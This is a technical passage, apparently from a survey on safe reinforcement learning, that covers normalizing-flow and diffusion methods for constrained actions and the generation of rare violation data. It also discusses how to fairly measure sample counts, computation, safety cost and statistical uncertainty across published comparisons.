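CAL needed the fewest steps and RESPO the most, but RESPO took the least time of the three older methods. SSM needed twice as many steps as CAL but took less than half the time. One likely reason is that SSM makes one update per environment step, while CAL uses a high update-to-data (UTD) ratio and many critics. Hardware may also explain part of the gap, since SSM ran on an RTX 5090 and some of the other methods on the older RTX 4090.

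A ranking by samples can therefore be very different from a ranking by time, and the better method depends on how long each step takes. Suppose computation took three hours for CAL and one for SSM. A physical quadrotor taking 100 steps a second would need 1.4 hours of flight with CAL and 2.8 with SSM, for totals of 4.4 and 3.8 hours. At ten steps a second, the totals would be 16.9 hours for CAL and 28.8 for SSM.

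The methods also reached different standards of safety. SSM had the smallest final tracking error on Quad3D, and its predictions that a starting state was safe were the most reliable. CAL's predictions were the least reliable on all three flight tasks, which isn't surprising for a method that limits only average safety cost. On a task where the flight path repeatedly approached the safety limit, RESPO's predictions were more reliable than SSM's.

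### Accuracy against safety on Quad3D

The number of candidates affects both accuracy and safety. The Quad3D target lies at ground level, on the edge of the safe region, so a small error there can cause a violation. The table shows results from 500 test runs for each setting, with random variations of standard deviation 0.3. Tracking error is the total distance from the target across all nine state variables.

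| Candidates | Final tracking error | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.32 | 2.2% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.6% |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0% |

Going from 8 candidates to 32 removed the observed violations but increased the error by 41%. With no violations in 500 runs, the true violation rate could still be about 0.6%. The trade-off doesn't always hold, since the error was larger with 16 candidates than with 32, and with smaller or larger random variations, violations didn't fall steadily as the number of candidates rose. A designer would have to test the number of candidates on each new task.

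### HalfCheetah and Swimmer

Li and colleagues also tested SSM on two simulated robots that had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The safety cost is the number of steps above the speed limit in a 1,000-step run, and the results in the table are averages over five random seeds. CAL and ALGD trained with a safety limit of 25. RESPO trained for 10 million steps and the others for one million.

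| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: safety cost | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |

SSM had the lowest safety cost on both tasks. On HalfCheetah, it also earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit of 25 unsafe steps. RAC's average reward there was high, but two of its five training runs produced policies that broke the speed limit at almost every step. On Swimmer, ALGD and RAC earned more reward than SSM and stayed within the 25-step limit. SSM aims for no violations, so it doesn't use the 25 unsafe steps that CAL and ALGD allow.

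The two groups used different versions of HalfCheetah, so ALGD's result on it does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that ALGD met its limit on every task. The result also depends on when ALGD was tested. Three quarters of the way through training, its average safety cost was 19.3, which was within the limit.

On these tasks, SSM replaced the simple gradient target with an estimate from 64 weighted samples, which is closer to ALGD's approach. The one-hour training time on Quad3D therefore doesn't apply to this version.

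### Flows that replace an optimisation

Sometimes a formula defines which actions are safe. For example, the two motor commands of Reacher, a simulated robot arm, might have to satisfy a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05. The usual solution is to project an unsafe action onto the nearest allowed one, as CAP does. CAP's limits are simple ranges, but more complicated constraints require an optimisation solver, which may have to run at every step.

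Projection can also stop the policy from learning. If the highest allowed action is 0.25, proposals of 0.8 and 0.9 both become 0.25. A small change in the proposal then does not change the projected action, so the gradient through the projection is zero.

Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, use a normalizing flow instead. As in PARROT, the policy chooses a vector z and the flow turns it into an action, but here the flow aims to produce only allowed actions. Each layer of the flow splits its input into two parts, z₁ and z₂. It leaves z₁ unchanged and replaces z₂ with

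(z₂ − t(z₁, s)) × exp(−k(z₁, s)),

where t and k are small neural networks that shift and scale it according to the state. Six such layers can bend a square of possible z values into a complicated set of allowed actions. Because the mapping is smooth and reversible, different values of z give different actions, and the gradient doesn't vanish as it does with projection.

The flow first has to learn from examples of allowed actions, which can be hard to find. In Reacher, the allowed actions form a circle that covers 3.9% of the square of possible actions, so most random guesses fall outside it. FlowPG uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving inside the allowed region, to collect a million examples in up to five minutes. Training the flow takes between 10 minutes and two hours.

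FlowPG's trained flow produced an allowed action 99.98% of the time on Reacher but only 86% to 97% of the time on four harder tasks. When the flow produces an action that isn't allowed, FlowPG calls a solver. The flow can also be unable to produce some allowed actions. On HalfCheetah it could produce only 78% of them, so it may miss the best action.

FlowPG trained two to three times faster than an earlier method that also avoids vanishing gradients but relies heavily on a solver. Plain projection trained even faster but earned less reward and proposed more forbidden actions.

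### Training a flow on violations

The same researchers later removed the need for examples. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a flow f, called CV-Flow, to minimise the average of

λ CV(f(z, s), s) − log |det ∂f/∂z|.

CV measures how far an action violates the constraints, and λ is a fixed weight of 1,000. The CV term pushes the flow's outputs into the allowed region. Alone, it could make the flow produce the same safe action every time, so the other term rewards more spread-out outputs. The agent's critic also learns to evaluate z directly, which avoids backpropagating through the flow while the policy is learning.

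The table shows how often three methods proposed a forbidden action during training, averaged over ten seeds. Each such proposal requires a call to the solver. The projection method is based on SAC. The ring constraint requires a₁² + a₂² to be between 0.04 and 0.05, which allows less than 1% of possible actions.

| Task | Projection | FlowPG | CV-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, circle | 16.5% | 0.03% | 1.7% |
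| Reacher, ring | 97.0% | 24.8% | 0.01% |
| Hopper, hollow sphere | 77.7% | 32.3% | 2.2% |
| HalfCheetah, power limit | 46.7% | 61.1% | 5.0% |

Over a million steps on the ring task, projection would call the solver about 970,000 times and CV-Flow about 100 times. On the ring and the hollow sphere, CV-Flow ran about ten times as many steps per second as the solver-based methods and at least twice as many as FlowPG. Its rewards were comparable to projection's. A generative model can therefore reduce computation when it replaces something slower. On the other tasks, where the optimisation is easy, CV-Flow ran at about the same speed as the alternatives.

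Flows are less suited to the pillar example. A continuous, reversible mapping can't split one connected range of z into two separate groups, so it must either leave out one side or include a narrow range of unsafe commands between them. A diffusion policy doesn't have this restriction because it adds fresh noise at each step.

For simple constraints, a designer can write the mapping by hand. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, do this for rectangles, circles and ellipses. If a wall restricts sideways movement to between −1 and 0.3, for example, the mapping

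a = −1 + 1.3 × (tanh z + 1)/2

turns every value of z into an allowed movement. It needs no pretraining or solver. In a simulation where an agent had to avoid obstacles and keep its battery charged, the policy satisfied its constraints throughout training. When several mappings run in sequence, a later one can undo the work of an earlier one, so the designer applies the most important constraint last.

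### Errors in the critic or the constraint

A learned policy of this kind can be only as safe as the critic or constraint that guides it. SSM's safety critic might give an unsafe action a value of −0.1 when the true value is 0.1, and the policy would treat the action as safe and pursue reward with it. If the critic's error were never more than 0.2, the designer could prevent this by accepting only values of −0.2 or less. But no one knows the largest error of a critic that is still learning, and Li and colleagues used no such margin in their experiments.

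CV-Flow has a similar problem when no formula for the safe actions is available. Brahmanage and colleagues then learn an approximation,

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + w(s) · a,

where c is positive in unsafe states and w is a neural network trained on the results of random actions. The flow learns to satisfy this approximation, and the solver that corrects its mistakes uses the same one. On two tasks where a spaceship had to avoid walls, 12.1% and 10.8% of training runs with CV-Flow still ended in a violation, compared with 23.7% and 13.6% for projection with SAC. These figures don't include crashes by the random agent that collected the data for the approximation.

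## Generating failures and other rare data

A safety critic learns which states are dangerous from records of violations, but a safe agent should produce as few violations as possible. The shortage is worst in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and can't collect more. People who record data on a physical robot usually stop it just before it hits something. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last states in such recordings meet the safety constraint, even though the robot would have crashed without the intervention. An algorithm that has no crashes in its data treats these states as safe.

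A generative model can supply the missing violations in four steps:

1. Fit the model to the logged data, so that it predicts the next state from a state and an action.
2. Start from stored states, try varied actions, and let the model produce what would follow, including states near or beyond the safety boundary.
3. Label each generated state as safe or unsafe.
4. Train the safety critic, and sometimes the policy, on a mixture of real and generated records.

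World-model agents do something similar with imagined rollouts, but they learn their labels from violations they have experienced. An agent that has experienced no violations needs another source for the labels in step 3.

### FISOR and datasets without violations

FISOR (Zheng et al., 2024) trains a diffusion policy on a fixed dataset. Like the later Safe Score Matching, it uses a critic that estimates the worst future violation to decide where to pursue reward and where to reduce violations.

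To determine whether the agent can stay safe, FISOR needs the lowest critic value across all actions. The critic is unreliable for actions missing from the dataset, so FISOR estimates this minimum from stored actions alone. It fits V(s) with a squared error that gives low values more weight than high ones, nine times as much in the setting Xue and colleagues used for navigation. If two stored actions have values of 0 and 1, V(s) becomes 0.1, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

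If a dataset has no violations, every state in it is labeled safe, so FISOR treats every state as safe and optimizes only for reward. Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using public recordings from which they deleted all unsafe steps. FISOR averaged 107 unsafe steps per run and exceeded the limit of 10 on every task. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran FISOR on the same benchmark's standard recordings, which include violations, and it met the same limit on 10 of those 17 tasks.

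### A written description of danger

PROCO, which Xue and colleagues published in May 2026, gets its labels from a written description. A large language model receives an explanation of each sensor reading, the safety rule and an instruction to be slightly more cautious than the rule requires. The model then writes a short program that labels each sensor reading 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.

The program must flag all 100 real unsafe records kept for this check and between 10% and 30% of the safe records. If it fails, the language model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, the robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from each hazard. The first program used that distance and flagged only 2% of the safe records. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the third and final program used 0.45 metres.

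This extra margin also reduces the effect of model errors, which grow with every simulated step. A robot that is bound to hit a hazard enters the wider zone earlier, so PROCO can detect the danger by simulating just one step.

To simulate that step, PROCO trains seven dynamics networks and keeps the best five. It starts from stored states, adds random noise to the policy's actions and predicts what follows. If any of the five networks predicts an unsafe state, PROCO labels the step unsafe. It keeps only the generated sequences that contain a violation and uses them only to train the safety critic. It trains the reward critic and the policy on real records. When Xue and colleagues used generated data for everything, average reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

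The table shows the results of adding PROCO to FISOR and two other offline methods. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest.

| Method | Unsafe steps per run | Tasks within the limit, of 17 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 107 | 0 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 6 | 15 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 50 | 1 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 7 | 12 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 70 | 2 | 0.38 |
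| LSPC with PROCO | 14 | 8 | 0.19 |

Improving safety greatly reduced the reward. On the four button-pressing tasks, FISOR with PROCO earned almost no reward, between −0.03 and 0.08, and still exceeded the limit on two of them.

Most of the improvement also came from the written rule, before PROCO generated anything. A version that only relabelled the stored data with the program averaged 13 unsafe steps per run, down from 107. Adding generated violations reduced this to 6 and raised the number of tasks within the limit from 7 to 15. Lengthening the simulations from one step to five raised the average to 44, mainly because of the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

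PROCO needs no new environment steps, and its extra computation is modest. Training the policy for one task took 1.88 hours on an Nvidia RTX 4090. The dynamics networks took another 35 minutes, the language model up to 12 minutes, and generating and labelling the data about two minutes. These additions lengthened training by 43%.

### Soft barriers

An earlier method avoids the labelling problem by requiring the designer to define the unsafe region in advance. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, train a generative model, a policy and a safety function together, using live runs in an unknown, random environment. Their model predicts

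s′ = G(s, a) + Σ(s) W,

where G gives the expected next state, W is random noise and Σ sets its size.

The safety function, called a barrier, assigns each state a nonnegative number B(s). B must be at least 1 in the unsafe region and at most η in the starting states, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever entering the unsafe region is then at most η. For example, if η is 0.05, the average of B starts at no more than 0.05. B reaches at least 1 in every run that becomes unsafe, so if more than 5% of runs did so, the average would have to rise above 0.05.

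Checking that the barrier function B doesn't rise on average requires many possible next states from the same starting point. The generative model can supply these, but a physical robot can't. B can also be trained on points inside the unsafe region that the robot has never visited.

In 500 test runs of a cart-pole task, the resulting policy was safe every time, compared with 89.3% of runs for PPO-Lagrangian and 84.2% for FOCOPS, another method that limits average safety cost. On a simulated drone, PPO-Lagrangian was also safe in every run. Training took about eight hours for the cart-pole task and a day for the drone.

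Wang and colleagues allow for model error by measuring the largest gap between real and generated runs, enlarging the unsafe region by that distance and training a new barrier. For the cart-pole task, this gave a safety probability of at least 86.6%. The figure isn't a strict guarantee, because training enforces the barrier conditions only on average over sampled states. It also applies only to the finished policy, since the model may be too inaccurate during learning for any bound to hold. The method assumes smooth dynamics, which rules out sudden contacts.

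### New safety limits without retraining

Many offline methods learn a policy for one safety limit, but Chen and colleagues' SDGD accepts a new limit at any time. Its diffusion model generates a whole segment of a trajectory at once, and the robot executes the first few steps before planning again.

During training, the model learns from recorded trajectories together with their total safety costs. It learns to remove noise both with and without a stated limit. To make a plan, it combines the two:

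direction = (1 + w) S(τ, l) − w S(τ) + λ ∇R(τ).

Here τ is the noisy plan, S(τ, l) is the denoising direction for plans within limit l, and S(τ) is the direction when no limit is given. The weight w amplifies the difference between the two directions, which pushes the plan more strongly toward staying within the limit. The last term moves the plan toward higher predicted reward.

Some earlier diffusion planners used the gradient of a cost predictor to enforce safety. Chen and colleagues found that such predictions correlated only weakly with the true safety cost. When they used a gradient for safety and the stated condition for reward, instead of the reverse, the planner exceeded its safety limit on all five tasks they tried.

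The reward gradient can still lead toward danger, because high-reward trajectories are often unsafe. SDGD therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward of any training trajectory with a violation in its first few steps. The penalty is large enough to rank all of these trajectories below those without an early violation.

With a limit of 10, SDGD stayed within the limit on 36 of 38 tasks and FISOR on 27. The average reward was 0.33 for SDGD and 0.35 for FISOR. On four tasks, a single trained model also worked with limits of 10, 20 and 30. In another test, it adjusted when the limit changed from 1 to 3 to 10 within a run.

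This flexibility moves computation from training to deployment. SDGD makes 2.1 decisions per second on an Nvidia A6000, about twice as many as either of two earlier diffusion planners. If retraining an ordinary policy for a new limit took two hours, SDGD would use as much machine time after about 15,000 decisions. A robot that acts ten times a second would have to execute about five actions from each plan before it could react to new information.

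SDGD doesn't solve the shortage of violations. If every recorded trajectory were safe, all of them would satisfy every limit, and the model couldn't learn what a tighter limit requires.

### Generated disturbances

Rare data can also mean unusual conditions, such as a worn motor or a heavier load. Two methods generate difficult conditions during training to make a policy more robust. Both measure success by reward, so their results don't show whether the policies also violate safety constraints less often.

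Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, adapt SAC to fixed datasets. For each recorded state and action, a variational autoencoder generates several possible next states. The critic then assumes that the bad ones are more likely than the data suggest. Its estimate of future value is

max over β ≥ 0 of −β log E(exp(−V(s′)/β)) − βδ,

where δ limits how far the probabilities can move from the model's. Suppose two next states are equally likely and have values of 0 and 10. Their average is 5. With δ = 0.1, the probability of the bad state can rise from 50% to about 72%, so the estimate falls to 2.8.

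An exact update has to find the best β separately for every state-action pair. DR-SAC instead trains one network to predict β for all of them, with five gradient steps per update. This took less than 2% of the exact version's training time and produced policies that were about as robust. On a simulated lunar lander, DR-SAC trained in 36 minutes, compared with 16 for SAC and 238 for RFQI, an older robust method. When Cui and colleagues changed the lander's engine power by 20%, DR-SAC earned a reward of 240, while the other methods earned less than 180. Using a diffusion model instead of the autoencoder took at least 4.5 times as long and gave similar robustness.

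*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) presents AD-RRL, a method that generates whole trajectories that go badly for the current policy. AD-RRL collects real trajectories, trains a diffusion model on them and shifts each denoising step toward lower predicted return. It limits the shift so that no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.1, a bad trajectory can become up to ten times as likely, and the policy in effect trains on the worst 10% of trajectories.

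AD-RRL trained for 1.5 million environment steps, and the methods without a learned model trained for 3 million. In tests with altered mass, friction or gravity, AD-RRL performed as well as or better than those methods on average, but its performance fell on some tasks when the changes were extreme. Foffano and colleagues suggest that their model rarely generates trajectories relevant to such changes because it is meant to generate ones that are plausible under the training environment's physics.

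### Are generated samples free data?

A generated sample depends only on the dataset, the model's assumptions and random numbers. It can help a critic make better use of the data, but it can't reveal new facts about the environment. If a robot has driven only on dry floors and the model's assumptions don't cover wet ones, generating more runs won't show how far the robot slides on a wet floor.

PROCO adds new information through the written safety rule, but it can miss whatever the rule leaves out. If the rule doesn't mention stairs, the program may label a generated fall down the stairs as safe. The program also can't detect a danger that the sensors don't show.

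Real violations are the most direct check on the labels. On a walking task with a speed limit, the first program missed 2 of the 100 unsafe records. The sensor measures speed only at the end of each step, and the speed during the step may differ, so the language model widened the margin. But a program that catches all 100 could still miss about 3% of similar violations, and the check doesn't cover kinds of accident that aren't among the 100.

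Designers can compare the model's predictions with real records held out of training. This finds errors in familiar conditions, but not dangers absent from the whole dataset. Disagreement between models can reveal an unfamiliar state, unless the models share the same mistake. To find dangers missing from both the data and the assumptions, designers need outside information or new tests under different conditions, which take more environment steps.

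The original dataset also belongs in the sample count. Cui and colleagues used a million recorded steps for each task, or about 28 hours on a robot that takes ten steps a second. Those steps came from a policy whose own training in the same environment had taken additional steps.

Xue and colleagues made their safe datasets by deleting unsafe steps from recordings. Their experiments show that an agent can learn from mostly safe recordings, but the agents that produced those recordings broke the safety rules.

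## Measuring samples, safety and computation fairly

Xue and colleagues deleted unsafe steps from their recordings, and no count of what their method needed includes those steps. Other comparisons in this field have similar gaps, so readers need to check what each paper counted before judging which of two agents learns faster or more safely.

### Counting environment steps

The most useful single figure is the number of environment steps after which an agent earns a target reward, keeps its safety cost within the limit, and continues to do both in every later test. Separate figures for reward and safety can mislead. An agent might meet the safety limit after 100,000 steps because it hardly moves, reach the target reward after 300,000 by cutting through danger zones, and not manage both together until step 900,000. Some training runs never do both. Averaging only the successful runs makes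 an unreliable method look fast, so a paper should also state how many failed.

A method's sample count should include all the data collected for it, including demonstrations and pretraining data. SAFER's flow, for instance, needed at least a million earlier steps before an agent could use it for 50,000 steps on a new task. The count should also include tuning. If a designer tries 20 settings for a million steps each and then trains the final agent for another million, the method has used 21 million steps. Tuning runs matter little in a fast simulator, but on a physical robot they may cause most of the accidents.

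Papers also differ in what they count as a step. *Simple, Good, Fast* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2025) tests a world model called SGF on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. The benchmark allows 400,000 environment steps, but the agent repeats each action four times, so it makes only 100,000 decisions. A method can therefore seem to need a quarter of the data if its paper counts decisions instead of environment steps.

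### The Safety Gym protocol

The protocol that Ray and colleagues proposed with Safety Gym tracks three quantities during training: the average reward per episode, the average safety cost per episode, and the cost rate,

ρ_c = total safety cost so far / total environment steps so far.

If episodes last 1,000 steps and the safety cost limit is 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per episode during training was within the limit. The rate includes all safety cost, not just the part above the limit, because equal totals usually mean equal risk.

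Ray and colleagues chose a rate instead of a total so that readers could compare training runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that a long run can hide early harm in the average. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and 5 in every 1,000 after that. Its cost rate is 0.1 after one million steps and 0.0145 after ten million, well below 0.025, but the early accidents still happened. For a physical robot, the total matters more. The rate also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent or swings between very safe and very unsafe episodes.

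To rank agents, Ray and colleagues place every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. Between two that meet it after equal training, one beats the other if it is better on reward or cost rate and at least as good on the other. To combine tasks, they divide each agent's reward and cost rate by those of plain PPO, and score violations as

max(0, J_c − d) / (J_c of PPO − d).

If the limit is 25, PPO averages 65, and the agent averages 35, then the score is 10/40 = 0.25. The score can't go below zero, so extra caution on one task doesn't cancel a violation on another.

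Safety Gym's default safety cost is 1 for any unsafe step, so a light touch and a hard crash count the same. In some CRAX tasks, the safety cost grows as the robot moves deeper into a hazard. But the total still mixes severity with duration, since ten steps at a depth of 0.1 add up to the same as one step at a depth of 1. A fuller record would include the number of violations and the worst one as well as the total.

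Safety cost measured during training is also a poor substitute for a separate test. In SafeOR-Gym, Ramanujam and colleagues flagged gaps between training and test results that exceeded both 100 units and 30%. P3O's safety cost had such a gap in four of eight environments.

Newer benchmarks have changed the scale of experiments more than the basic measures. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps with three random seeds. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues used 500 million steps and ten seeds, and tested each final policy for 128 episodes. A Safety Gym reward of 1 means only that an agent did as well as PPO, whereas SafeOR-Gym compares agents with the best possible reward when every constraint is satisfied, which an optimisation solver can calculate for a deterministic planning problem. Ramanujam and colleagues count an environment as reasonably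 solved if an agent comes within 35% of that reward and keeps its safety cost below 25.

### What each measure of computation leaves out

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Gradient updates | The size of the networks and batches, and any imagined experience behind each update |
| Floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) | Time spent moving data, and delays when operations have to run in sequence |
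| GPU-hours | The type of graphics processor, how busy it was, and work on ordinary processors |
| Wall-clock time | The number of machines, and how much work ran in parallel |
| Peak memory | How long the work takes |
| Time per action | The slowest actions, if the figure is an average |

The simulator's effect on wall-clock time depends on how many simulations run in parallel. Tomilin and colleagues ran CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few parallel simulations, but it peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps a second, depending on the task, and ran out of memory beyond 256 simulations. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps a second on a humanoid task and about a million on two others. Simulating 500 million steps takes just over eight minutes at a million steps a second and almost seven hours at 20,000.

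The slowest decisions matter most when measuring time per action. A robot that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each decision. A planner that averages 60 milliseconds is still unsuitable if one decision in 50 takes 300 milliseconds.

### Seeds and intervals

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It affects the network's initial weights and the agent's exploration, so the same algorithm can learn well with one seed and fail with another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. The average score of n independent training runs has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, so halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

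Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their methods with 20 seeds to see how many were necessary. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly after that. A few seeds can also give a narrow interval by chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

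Averages over a few seeds are especially unreliable when each run either succeeds or fails completely. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, scoring about −130 if it succeeds and −200 if it fails. One algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds, one of which succeeded, but −144.9 over ten seeds, eight of which succeeded.

Repeating a training run can also change the result considerably. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports five pairs of repeated runs in which reward differed by up to 47%. In four of the pairs, one run had more than twice the other's safety cost at some point.

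Bootstrap intervals estimate this uncertainty without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A program draws n scores at random from the n actual scores, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The program should draw whole training runs first, because a thousand test episodes with one policy give no information about what another seed would produce. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) draws seeds first and then test items within each seed. With only three seeds, however, only ten combinations of seeds are possible, so the interval is rough.

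In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues recommended combining bootstrap intervals with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores left after removing the lowest and highest quarters, with the number removed from each end rounded down. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, uses nine seeds and averages the middle five. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that several well-known improvements on Atari 100k disappeared or reversed once they accounted for uncertainty.

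Large benchmarks also produce false differences by chance. If 100 pairs of methods are equal, tests at the 95% level will still find a difference in about five of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

### When the average is safe but some runs aren't

The interquartile mean suits reward better than safety, because it may discard the dangerous runs. Suppose nine training runs produce policies with safety costs of 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 200 and 400. The ordinary mean is 76, but the interquartile mean is 13.2, well within a limit of 25, although two of the nine policies are very unsafe.

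An interquartile mean can also hide a failure on an entire task. For PIGDreamer, Huang and colleagues calculated interquartile means from three training runs on each of five tasks. Removing the three highest of those 15 safety costs could exclude every run on one task, so a method could fail that task completely and still score well. Their separate graphs for each task would show such a failure.

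Ordinary averages can also hide unsafe training runs. In Li and colleagues' tests of Safe Score Matching, another method, RAC, had an average safety cost of 14.5 on Swimmer, within the limit of 25. But the standard deviation across its five training runs was 28.4, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. One run at about 65 and four at about 2, for example, would give these figures. Papers should therefore state how many training runs met the limit and the safety cost of the worst one.

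### The rule of three

When tests find no violations at all, a bootstrap interval is useless, since every draw also contains none. A simple calculation gives a better answer. If a policy has probability p of a violation in each independent episode, the probability of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. The designer needs about 3,000 clean episodes to lower this upper bound to 0.1%, which takes 83 hours of driving at 100 seconds per episode. If one of the 3,000 episodes contains a violation, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

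Two-sided 95% intervals have a slightly higher upper limit than the rule of three, because they allow only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a range of 0% to 7.1% for an event that occurred in none of 50 training runs, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%.

The episodes have to be independent. If 3,000 episodes reuse the same 50 floor layouts, they may provide little more evidence than 50 episodes would. The bound also applies only to the policy and conditions tested.

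A designer who plans to retrain the agent needs to know how often training produces an unsafe policy, so each training run counts as one trial. The exact formula is better than 3/n here, because 3/n is too rough when n is small. If five training runs all produce safe policies, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, and with ten runs it could be as high as 26%. Testing those ten policies for more episodes wouldn't reduce this figure.

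### How published comparisons can mislead

Safe Score Matching's HalfCheetah results show how much a comparison depends on the number of training steps. RESPO trained for ten times as long as the other methods and finished with a reward of 2,323, but its reward after one million steps was about 447. Comparing final rewards ignores the extra data RESPO used, while comparing rewards at one million steps puts it at a disadvantage because it was designed to start slowly. Li and colleagues report both rewards, so readers can choose the one that fits their problem.

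The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the policy that researchers test, can change which methods appear safe, as it did for ALGD. Li and colleagues tested each method at its best checkpoint on the flight tasks, but at its last checkpoint on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. On HalfCheetah, CAL's average safety cost was below the limit of 25 after each of the first three quarters of training (15.8, 23.1 and 22.2), but above it at the end (28.3).

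Picking the best checkpoint also favors lucky measurements. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true safety cost of 25, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 20 measurements will average about 16. *RLDISCOVER* corrects for a similar bias by retesting its selected algorithms, and the new scores were lower on seven of nine tasks. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a checkpoint with one set of episodes and reporting results from another. On a physical robot, the episodes used to choose the checkpoint also count as samples.

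Converting training times between types of hardware adds guesswork. SGF trained in 1.5 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. To compare this with times that others had measured on different hardware, Robine and colleagues assumed that an A100 is twice as fast as an older V100. This converts SGF's time to three hours, a quarter of DreamerV3's. If the A100 were only 1.5 times as fast as the V100 for this program, SGF would be 5.3 times as fast as DreamerV3. If the A100 were three times as fast, SGF would be 2.7 times as fast as DreamerV3.

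Uneven tuning can matter more than the difference between algorithms. On a CRAX box-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues changed only PPO's clip range, which limits how far each update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian and two related methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting all three ahead of FOCOPS. Small choices in the code can have similar effects. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites Engstrom and colleagues, who found that such choices explained most of the published performance gap between PPO and the older method TRPO.

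A fair comparison gives every method the same number of tuning runs and chooses settings with seeds that don't appear in the final results. Li and colleagues partly followed this practice for RAC, whose standard settings are meant for three million steps. They retuned it for one million steps using separate seeds, but earlier results had influenced which settings they tried.

### Four matched comparisons

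A matched comparison gives two agents the same budget of one resource (environment steps, computation, time or violations) and then compares their reward and safety. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much of each resource a plain agent and an agent with a world model need to reach the same standard, assuming that they stop acting while they update their networks.

| Shared budget | Plain agent needs | Agent with world model needs | First to reach the standard |
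|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | World model |
| Computation | 2.8 GPU-hours | 11.1 GPU-hours | Plain |
| Time, simulator at 1,000 steps a second | 3.1 hours | 11.2 hours | Plain |
| Time, robot at 10 steps a second | 30.6 hours | 16.7 hours | World model |
| Violations | 20,000 unsafe steps | 6,000 unsafe steps | World model |

The agent with a world model is less safe per step here, with 30 unsafe steps in every 1,000 compared with 20, but it has fewer violations in total because it needs so few steps.

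Comparing agents over an equal number of steps is right when data are scarce, but it ignores extra computation. For example, PIGDreamer trained for 28% longer than SafeDreamer over the same number of steps on the harder tasks. Comparing agents at equal computation is most useful when both run on the same type of hardware. Comparing them at equal training time is more practical, but the result applies only to one combination of simulator and machine. It can also reverse a result, as it did when Lim and Yoo compared 8,000 parallel simulations with their standard setup.

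To compare agents at equal violations, researchers stop each one when its total reaches a fixed number and test its policy at that point. They also need a maximum number of steps, because a very cautious agent might never reach that number. This comparison would have been informative in the driving experiment with COX-Q and CAL. COX-Q had more unsafe events during training, so it must have reached CAL's total before its own training ended, and its policy at that point would be the one to compare with CAL's.

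### Testing what an added model contributes

Researchers often measure the value of a density model or world model by removing it and training the agent again, which is called an ablation. But this also removes the computation that the model used. More updates or a larger critic can reduce an agent's need for data without any added model, so part of the apparent benefit may come from computation alone. A fair test needs four agents:

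1. The full method.
2. The same algorithm without the added model.
3. The second agent with enough extra updates to match the full method's computation.
4. The second agent with a larger network that brings its computation to the same level.

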